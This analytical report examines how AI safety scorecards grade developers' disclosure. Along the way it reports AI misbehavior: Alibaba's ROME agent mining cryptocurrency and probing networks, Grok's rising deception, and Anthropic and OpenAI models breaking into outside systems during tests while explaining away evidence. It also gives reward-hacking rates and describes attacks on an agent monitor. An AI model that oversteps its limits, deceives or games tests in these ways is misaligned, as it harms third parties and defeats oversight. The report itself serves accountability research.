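Alibaba's researchers were training ROME, an AI agent with 30 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. During a routine run, ROME began probing internal networks without being told to. It opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The research team didn't notice, but Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations, and the suspicious traffic kept coinciding with particular training episodes.

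The researchers disclosed this themselves in a December 2025 paper about their training system, and Forbes covered it the following March. If they had left it out, outsiders would probably never have known, because it all happened inside the company's own systems.

Reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity". (Propensity means how often a model tends to behave in a certain way, not whether it can.) The Future of Life Institute doesn't say which disclosure they meant, but ROME is the only plausible candidate in Alibaba's entry for the Current Harms domain. Although the reviewers credited Alibaba's openness, the behavior itself may still have lowered its grade, because the institute lists the incident among real-world harms that "pull down the grades" of companies with good benchmark results. It adds that reviewers thought Alibaba had "properly addressed"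 the problem.

The grades don't clearly show that reporting misbehavior helps or hurts a developer. Alibaba rose from a D+ to a C- in Current Harms, but Z.ai rose from a D to the same C- without a comparable disclosure. The incident recorded for Z.ai was a public rebuke from a Chinese government body for collecting more data than users had authorized. Benchmark results are a more likely explanation for both grades. Alibaba's model had the highest average on one Stanford safety benchmark, and Z.ai's had the highest on another.

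Being open about ROME, a research model, did not help Alibaba in Risk Assessment, where its grade fell from a D to an F. That domain covers flagship models, and the institute found no information about tests for deception or misalignment on Qwen 3.5 Max, Alibaba's main product.

It is also unclear why reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with the incident properly. Its entry describes no repairs. It does list emergency procedures, including a round-the-clock duty roster and a tested ability to restore an earlier version of a model within 12 hours. The entry labels these as survey answers, but Alibaba Cloud did not respond to the survey. The answers may be from Z.ai, which did respond and which the institute praises elsewhere for its incident response. If reviewers took them for Alibaba's, they may have credited Alibaba with another company's precautions.

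### xAI's deception results

xAI published its bad results itself, in the model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It had used MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and a test of sycophancy. The card reported that both deception and manipulation had increased.

The Future of Life Institute, in its summary of reviewers' comments on risk assessment, quotes one reviewer who found "gaping holes" in xAI's work, including no data on whether Grok could carry out AI research. It also mentions weak elicitation and "a regressing Grok 4 model with concerning propensities". The gaps and weak elicitation are faults in the testing, while the last remark is about the model's behavior. The main evidence for that remark in the risk assessment domain is xAI's own report, so xAI supplied material for criticism by being candid.

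The institute doesn't put "concerning propensities" in quotation marks, so the phrase may be its own and not a reviewer's. xAI also uses the phrase in its safety framework to name this category of tests. The remark reads as a criticism, but it doesn't prove that any reviewer lowered a grade because of the results.

xAI's Risk Assessment grade fell by one step, from a D to a D-. One step in one domain is worth about 0.05 overall, which is what xAI needed to get a D- instead of an F. But Anthropic and OpenAI fell further in the same domain, and without any comparable remark about their models' behavior. xAI also still did better than the four companies that had reported nothing about misalignment. It had published tests on biology and hacking as well, so the deception results can't take all the credit for that.

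Outside tests make the remark about Grok look rather selective. The evidence for Current Harms includes MASK scores from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that ran the test on models from eight of the nine companies. Lower scores are better on MASK, and GPT-5.5 scored 9.9, Grok 4.3 scored 48.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8 and Mistral Large 3 scored 58.6. Google DeepMind's model did worse than xAI's, yet the published comments don't mention its dishonesty, and the account of Google's own misalignment tests doesn't mention MASK. The comparison is imperfect because the Center tested a newer Grok than the one in xAI's model card, but the remark still went to xAI, which had reported the problem itself.

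### Praise for Anthropic's tests

One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming and misalignment, which it had published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. They included SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic had also reviewed episodes from the model's training and a sample of its use by staff. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an unreleased version with access to the model's full written reasoning, and Anthropic summarized the findings in the card.

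In this comment, the reviewers credit Anthropic for doing the testing, not for its openness or for Claude's behavior. The results were also mostly reassuring. Claude had become only slightly better at acting covertly, and Anthropic thought its alignment was similar to its predecessor's. The case therefore can't show how reviewers would treat a similarly thorough report on a model that had behaved badly.

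Anthropic's grade in the domain fell despite the praise. The reasons given in the comments concern the quality of the assessment. Reviewers complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". None of the nine companies had run a trial on its current flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm, although Anthropic had run one on Opus 4.6.

### Who reveals an incident

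ROME was unusual because outsiders revealed most of the serious incidents in the Future of Life Institute's evidence. Bloomberg reported that Grok had generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a 24-hour period. xAI first blamed users, then announced new restrictions that investigators found did not cover the separate Grok app. Unsealed court filings alleged that Meta's chief executive had approved letting minors use romantic and sexual chatbots, which Meta disputed. Families sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they linked to chatbots.

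Reviewers criticized all four companies over these incidents, whereas they credited Alibaba for its response to ROME. The published comments on Current Harms don't mention Anthropic's disclosure that hackers had used its coding tool against about thirty targets, a case of misuse by people rather than misbehavior by the model. The reviewers' criticism of Anthropic in that domain was about military work, including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school.

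This could mean that reviewers are gentler with companies that come forward. But the incidents that outsiders exposed also included alleged contributions to deaths and sexual images of children, while the evidence on ROME includes no reports of injuries. Reviewers could have written much the same comments if they had considered only the harm, regardless of who disclosed it.

Misbehavior can even count as evidence of good practice. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it made the model too flattering. OpenAI cited the withdrawal in its survey response as proof that it could quickly restore an earlier version, and the institute included it in the evidence on how OpenAI responds to incidents.

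### Five situations, four scorecards

The table compares the outcomes of five situations under each scorecard. "Inferred" marks an outcome that follows from the scorecard's rules but that no published grade or comment confirms.

| Situation | AI Safety Index | SaferAI ratings | AI Lab Watch | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and reports a bad result | Credit for testing; reviewers may mark down the result | No effect | Credit for testing and sharing (inferred) | A point, however bad the result, if it meets the rules on detail and timing |
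| It tests and stays silent | No credit for the test | No effect | Little or no credit (inferred) | No point for results |
| It does not test | No credit | No effect, although failing to promise tests lowers the score | Little or no credit; xAI got 1% for risk assessment | No point for results |
| It discloses an incident itself | Possible credit for openness; the harm may still count against it | No effect (inferred) | Credit for sharing | A point for reporting misuse or security incidents; probably none for misbehavior (inferred) |
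| Others expose the incident | The harm and the company's response both count | No effect (inferred) | No credit for sharing; any penalty up to Stein-Perlman (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |

The EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral signed, requires companies to evaluate their models for risks such as loss of control. Mistral may have run such tests and shared the results only with regulators, but a grader can't tell. In China, binding rules require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, so officials there may also know of some incidents that the public doesn't.

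A company can remove doubt about whether it tested by admitting that it didn't, but reviewers did not visibly reward this. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The institute found no public information either way for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. All four companies got an F in Risk Assessment. The transparency index, by contrast, gives a point for such an admission. Its 2024 edition took a similar approach. Wan and colleagues write that several companies added to their disclosures by clarifying that they used no human labor to create training data.

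### When silence pays

The Future of Life Institute warns that developers have "inherent incentives to under-report alarming results" or to choose lenient tests, because a bad result can delay a release. A scorecard can add to these incentives.

Suppose a company would get a B (3.0) for publishing a reassuring result, a D (1.0) for an alarming one and a C (2.0) for publishing nothing. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the result will be alarming. If it has to publish whatever it finds, testing would earn it an average of 1.8 (40% of 3.0 plus 60% of 1.0), which is less than the 2.0 it would get by not testing.

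If the company can hide an alarming result, its expected grade is 2.4 (40% of 3.0 plus 60% of 2.0). That makes testing the better choice, but the public sees only the good results. A scorecard with these grades discourages companies from reporting alarming results that are easy to hide, and from testing when results are hard to hide.

State laws make some results harder to hide. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their safety frameworks. A company that feared bad results could respond by promising fewer tests in its framework. SaferAI's ratings discourage this, because a company that promises less gets a lower score.

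Companies that say nothing at all don't match this example in the July 2026 index, because they got an F in Risk Assessment, below xAI's D-. In December 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud the same D. It noted that xAI had shared more about its risk assessments, and told the other two to establish "basic model evaluations". xAI got no visible advantage from publishing more, although companies with the same letter grade can differ by almost 0.3 points.

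DeepSeek already has an F in Risk Assessment, so publishing terrible test results for V4 couldn't lower that grade and would probably raise it by showing that the company had run tests. DeepSeek might lose points in Current Harms, where it has a D-.

A company that reports on most risks has a greater temptation to leave one out. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reported tests for manipulation as a separate risk. The institute noted the omission for Meta, but two reviewers still called OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest. If xAI had left out its deception results, its assessment would have had one more gap among several, and reviewers would have had one fewer bad finding to read. It is impossible to know whether that would have raised xAI's grade, but the grading rules don't guarantee that it wouldn't.

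Companies can also choose easier tests. The developers used different methods to look for misalignment, so a grader who compares their results is partly comparing how thoroughly they looked. A grader who marks down bad results without adjusting for these differences will tend to favor the company with the weakest test.

### Why harm still has to count

Reviewers can't ignore bad results. If a grade rewarded only candor, a company that released a deceptive model and disclosed the deception could rank above one that said less about a safer model. This would mislead anyone who used the grades to decide which models to worry about. Companies could also publish an alarming system card and treat that disclosure as permission to release the model.

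xAI's case shows why a critic might object to more than the test result. It released Grok 4.1 even though it had measured more deception, and the Future of Life Institute says that no procedure connects a breach of xAI's danger thresholds to a decision about release. Reviewers can reasonably criticize that. xAI deserves credit for publishing the results, but publishing them doesn't excuse how it acted on them.

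One remedy is to score candor and harm separately. The candor score would cover whether a developer tested its model, published the results and methods, and disclosed incidents before others did. The harm score would use tests that outsiders run on every model, along with known incidents, regardless of who revealed them. Reporting a bad result would then raise a developer's candor score, and the harm score would not depend on how frank each developer was about its testing.

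The institute could remove the conditions about harm from the Risk Assessment scale and grade harm only under Current Harms, which is already part of its scorecard. Under Risk Assessment, reviewers would then credit xAI for running MASK. Under Current Harms, they would compare Grok's dishonesty with Gemini's, using scores from the same outside tester.

This wouldn't solve the problem for incidents that only the company knows about, such as ROME. Including them in the harm score penalizes companies for reporting them, but leaving them out omits some of the most important evidence. A grader could give extra credit for reporting an incident and an extra penalty for concealing one, but the credit might have to be large.

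Suppose an incident lowers a company's harm score by 1.0 point, and the company loses another 2.0 points for candor if outsiders reveal that it kept quiet. With a 10% chance of exposure, a company that conceals the incident loses an average of 0.3 points (10% of 3.0). Reporting the incident would lose it fewer points only if the grader gave more than 0.7 points of credit for doing so, which would cancel most of the penalty for the harm. With a 50% chance of exposure, concealment would lose the company 1.5 points on average, so reporting would be better for its grade even without credit.

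The two scores would also have to stay separate, because a company could still offset harm with candor in the institute's overall grade, and people who read only that grade would not know it had done so.

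## Do good grades mean that outsiders learn the truth?

Good grades for openness show that a company publishes more than its competitors, but outsiders may still not know what its models have done. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three best grades for information sharing in the AI Safety Index. Over the following months, the public learned that incidents had happened at all three companies before the grades came out.

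### How far the scorecards agree

If several groups grade the same companies and reach similar results, there is some reason to believe those results. Five companies appear in the 2025 editions of all four main scorecards. The table ranks these five against each other, with their scores in brackets. The SaferAI scores are the ones Stelling and colleagues gave to safety frameworks.

| Company | AI Safety Index (December 2025) | SaferAI ratings | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
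|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) | 1 (46) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) | 3 (35) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.08) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) | 2 (41) |
| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) | 5 (14) |
| Meta | 5 (1.10) | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) | 4 (31) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, the calculation goes like this:

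1. Subtract each company's SaferAI rank from its AI Safety Index rank. This gives 0 for Anthropic, 0 for OpenAI, -1 for Google DeepMind, -1 for xAI and 2 for Meta.
2. Square the differences and add them up: 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.
3. Multiply the sum by 6, which gives 36.
4. Divide by n(n² - 1), where n is the number of companies. With five companies this is 5 × 24 = 120, and 36/120 = 0.30.
5. Subtract the result from 1, which gives a correlation of 0.70.

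SaferAI's correlation with each of the other two scorecards is also 0.70. The AI Safety Index has a correlation of 0.80 with both AI Lab Watch and the transparency index, and those two put the five companies in the same order.

These numbers are weak evidence because they cover only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings would have a correlation of 0.70 or more with any given ranking. Two unrelated scorecards would therefore agree this well about 12% of the time.

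The result also depends heavily on small changes in the data. In December 2025, xAI scored 0.07 points higher than Meta in the AI Safety Index. If Meta had been ahead instead, the correlation with SaferAI would have been 0.90. Without Anthropic, which came first everywhere, the correlation for the remaining four companies would be only 0.40.

Anthropic's first place is the most solid finding, but the graders didn't reach it independently. They all relied on much the same company documents, so if a company left something out, all four scorecards could miss it and still agree.

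Scorecards that agree on overall rankings can disagree about openness on risk. AI Lab Watch and the transparency index rank the five companies identically on total score. But in AI Lab Watch's category for sharing risk information, xAI came third of the five with 28%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. In the transparency index's six groups of risk-related indicators, xAI came last with 6 points out of 30. The correlation between these two risk rankings is about 0.67.

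### Why graders disagree

Ratings of corporate sustainability have the same problem, and they cover far more companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance ratings of 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The AI scorecards' correlations are higher, but they are based on the ranks of only five companies, so they don't show that the scorecards' makers agree more.

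The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and then split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%)** is disagreement about how to judge the same subject. One agency might judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.
- **Scope (38%)** is disagreement about what to cover. One agency might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
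- **Weight (6%)** is disagreement about how much each subject should count.

They also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a firm tended to score it higher on individual categories. The AI Safety Index's reviewers could easily have the same bias, since each reviewer judges a whole domain at once and knows which company they are grading.

There are too few AI companies to repeat the calculation, but the scorecards differ in all three ways. The difference in scope is the easiest to see, since the AI Safety Index counts a company's position on AI laws, the transparency index counts its water use, and SaferAI counts neither. Measurement probably explains much of the disagreement about xAI, because AI Lab Watch and the transparency index both cover risk disclosure but measure it differently.

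Weights seem to matter less here too. If AI Lab Watch had given its seven categories equal weight, Anthropic would have scored about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Meta and xAI would have tied at about 4%, and the order would otherwise have stayed the same. In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI earned a point and Anthropic didn't, one on bug bounties for AI flaws and one on the policy for keeping and deleting data, so no sensible choice of weights would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

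Readers therefore can't fix much by adjusting the weights to suit their own priorities. They would do better to check what a scorecard covers and what evidence its makers accept.

### Incidents that the grades missed

The Future of Life Institute assumes that official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. The incidents that came to light after its July 2026 index can help test how much it misses by making that assumption. An incident can stay hidden because the company doesn't know about it or because the company knows and says nothing, so the date the company found out matters as much as the date of the incident.

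Anthropic, which had a B+ for information sharing, has published detailed dates. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to work in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

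The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic says neither it nor the partner that built the tests knew about the mistake until July, when OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic started searching its records on July 23, found all three incidents the next day, and began notifying the affected organizations on July 27. It published its account on July 30.

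The public therefore learned of the incidents about three months after the first ones occurred, but only six days after Anthropic did. If those dates are right, Anthropic discovered the problem late rather than concealing it. The evidence was in transcripts that Anthropic already had but nobody had read carefully enough. Anthropic acknowledged that better monitoring could have exposed the problem sooner.

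In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that its July search of about 141,000 test runs had missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the first three incidents. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore helped expose the fourth incident before the investigators had started work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

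The January incident and the earliest of the others happened before June 3, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the July index. Even a more suspicious grader would have missed them, because Anthropic itself didn't know about them. The B+ may well have been a fair grade for the company's openness, but it couldn't show whether Anthropic was watching its models closely enough to detect such incidents.

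Google DeepMind had a B-, but outsiders learned about a May incident from the press, and Google confirmed it only afterward, in September. If the company knew in May, it stayed silent for about four months. If it found out shortly before the press report, the case is more like Anthropic's.

OpenAI, also with a B-, notified Australia late of an incident in June. This was apparently the hacking of an Australian government website that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists among the cases companies admitted after the Hugging Face attack. Late notice doesn't prove concealment either, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. But the graders had a warning, since OpenAI had admitted in the institute's survey that it had no written rule requiring such notices, which makes late notice more likely.

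OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack faster, though it had less choice. Its agents attacked the site on July 11–13, and Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company made the connection on July 20, and it told the public the next day.

More may come out because California has sued OpenAI, and a court can compel a company to hand over internal records, which the publisher of a scorecard can't do. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, but that is only an allegation.

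None of this shows that the three best-graded companies have more incidents than the rest. They run many tests on very capable models, and at least one of them, Anthropic, searched its past records. A company that tests little and keeps few records would find fewer incidents. The lack of similar news about Mistral or DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that their models behave better.

### Honest reports can still be wrong

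Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed within weeks. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew part of this in a later assessment, and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

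One experiment was particularly strong evidence against the earlier explanation. Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the case that most worried the company, from various points in the incident, and edited the evidence the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

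Someone who graded Anthropic's openness on July 31 could reasonably have given it full credit for an explanation that the company later abandoned. Anthropic says it published quickly, after only a preliminary analysis. Outsiders were still better off with that early account than with none.

Readers of the system cards had no warning either. The cards had described milder forms of the same behavior, but Anthropic says its tests before release didn't indicate misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. A system card can fully and accurately describe every test a company ran and still give readers the wrong idea of how a model will behave.

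Published conclusions may also lack support. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could speed up AI research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR criticized the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Stein-Perlman raised similar objections on AISafetyClaims.org, but he had to work from public documents.

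Even published results can change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI changed several benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra after first publishing them on September 3. Some changes made Astra look better, and some made Anthropic's models look worse. OpenAI may simply have been correcting mistakes, but a grader who copied the figures on the first afternoon would have had different evidence from one who looked the next day.

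### Testing the models directly

Outsiders can get around these problems by testing the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by two professors at Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with results from 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios where the model could cheat, and reports how often it does.

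The technology news site iAfrica gave these rates, shown here beside the July 2026 grades for information sharing:

| Model | Reward hacking rate | Developer's Information Sharing grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | B- |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | B+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | D |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | B- |

(If Gray Swan had run each scenario once and scored it pass or fail, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%. A rate of 0.8% therefore implies repeated runs or some form of partial scoring.)

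OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grade for openness, yet Google's model cheated nearly 80 times as often as OpenAI's. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because the model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, isn't its most advanced. Its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on prompt injection, where attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. A model can evidently be safe in one respect and unsafe in another, and its developer's openness doesn't predict which risks it handles well.

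Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has close ties to the companies it tests. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Forbes BiH article in Bosnian, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as users of Gray Swan's security services. Gray Swan's chief scientist and co-founder, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia.

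The results don't seem to favor clients. Google DeepMind and xAI did very badly on reward hacking, and Nvidia's open models were among the worst on both reward hacking and prompt injection. People will still question OpenAI's first place on reward hacking because of Kolter's position, and publishing full transcripts would help to answer them.

Developers may also know this kind of test too well. In a May funding announcement, Gray Swan (2026) said that developers had built its benchmarks into their own pre-release safety evaluations. A company that uses these tests during development can fix the particular faults they expose. Those fixes are useful, but they make a good score on similar tests less informative about faults the tests don't cover.

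Something like this may have happened with an earlier version of Astra. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was skeptical. In comments quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, he thought that a fall in specific misbehaviors from a high rate to almost zero suggested "whack-a-mole" rather than a solution to the underlying problem.

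The UK's AI Security Institute then gave Astra a simulated task modeled on the summer's incidents, and Astra attacked targets outside the permitted limits and deceived people. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The test ran with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI's figures and the institute's can both be correct, since OpenAI's cover ordinary coding work and the institute's cover a situation designed to provoke such behavior. The institute's result doesn't contradict Gray Swan's 0.8% either, because Gray Swan tested a later version, but it is a good reason not to read 0.8% as a measure of general honesty.

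Direct tests don't depend on a developer's candor, and they give every model the same tasks. They are the best available way to learn how a released model behaves in a given situation. They can't show what an unreleased model did inside the company, or whether the company left an alarming result out of a system card.

Outside testers sometimes find incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK institute, not Anthropic, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a test.

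### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone has to see a company's internal records to find out what happens before release. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact some information, such as customer data and some details of how it builds its models.

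Anthropic's evaluators must also be independent of the company, so they can't hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic has approached other possible evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, and plans three levels of access. Some of these evaluators would need permission to publish.

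OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behavior |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed |
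| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI and Goodfire haven't defined |

Apollo's work is the most relevant to what scorecards miss. It will check, among other claims, the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use, which no outsider can judge from a system card. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess.

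*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learns from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

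This is still better than some earlier terms. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its report to OpenAI for approval.

However, OpenAI's program falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That is a serious weakness, because an employee with bad news may not want the company to know who they are. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that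 no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors see. The objection is fair, although even restricted assessors will see far more than the people who write scorecards.

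Full access is also of limited use to a small team that has time to read only a fraction of the material. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt, one of the three, described as often wrong or overconfident.

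The embedded evaluators have not yet proved useful, but separate investigations show that inside access can uncover problems. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A low rate of flagged misbehavior means less if the monitor has such weaknesses, and a grader who reads only OpenAI's published rates cannot find them.

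In November METR also reported on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If she is right, outsiders learned something important that was not in any of the company's public documents at the time.

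Outsiders did not learn everything METR did. METR says Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

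His second reason is serious because publishing a recipe for faster AI development could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But withholding it means that readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but readers still can't check the answer themselves.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed on the terms with them. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, so a company covered by the law won't be able to end outside scrutiny by letting a contract expire. Regular audits should also make it easier to see whether a company is improving.

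How much audits reveal will depend on what the auditors examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists three main functions of outside assessments, including confirmation and robustness. A confirmatory assessment checks how a developer carried out its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions, while a robustness assessment uses independent methods.

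A confirmatory audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised or left an alarming result out of its report. Auditors could also compare the date on an internal incident report with the date the company told the authorities. Outsiders would need that evidence to tell whether the company hid the incident or discovered it late. If the results stay confidential, though, the public will learn little more than that an audit took place.

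Such an audit would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had no incident reports to hand over because it didn't know the incidents had happened. An auditor would have had to search the test transcripts independently, and Anthropic's own first search missed one of the four incidents.

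## Do developers disclose more because they are graded?

Developers disclose more when a scorecard's publisher questions them directly. There is much less evidence that a published grade makes a company more open afterwards, and several companies have become less open while being graded.

### What would show an effect

A company that publishes information after getting a low grade for not disclosing it may be responding to the grade. It may also be preparing for a new law, copying a competitor or recovering from a scandal. A change in disclosure is good evidence that the grade had an effect if it came after the grade, concerns an item the scorecard covers, and is not explained by any of these other causes.

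Comparing graded developers with ungraded ones would also help show whether grading increases disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from face recognition. In 2017 researchers showed that three companies' systems worked much better for some demographic groups than others. A year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably. Two companies that the researchers hadn't tested the first time still had gaps about as large as the first three had started with. All five sold similar products in the same market, so the public test probably caused the improvement.

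Researchers can rarely compare graded AI developers with ungraded ones because scorecards cover most of the large developers at once. The best alternatives are to study companies that a scorecard adds later and items that no law requires developers to publish.

### The rise from 37 to 58

The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The 100 indicators stayed the same, but the method changed. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for information about ten companies. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to write reports, and 14 agreed.

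The 14 developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of it earned points, it accounts for about 17 of the 21 points by which the average score rose. The rest of the increase could come from information the first search missed, newer models, or the different group of companies.

Three companies were graded on the same model both times, so a change of model cannot explain their higher scores. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. About half of AI21 Labs' points in 2024 came from information it had not published before, so outsiders learned more about Jurassic-2 through the index.

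The first round of grades may not have had much to do with it, though. The eight developers that Bommasani and colleagues had also scored in 2023 averaged 58.3 points in 2024, while the six newcomers averaged 57.5. In the face recognition study, the companies that had been tested before did much better than the others. Here they had almost no advantage, which suggests that the request for a report mattered more than the earlier grade. (The newcomers could have read the first edition and prepared for the second, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

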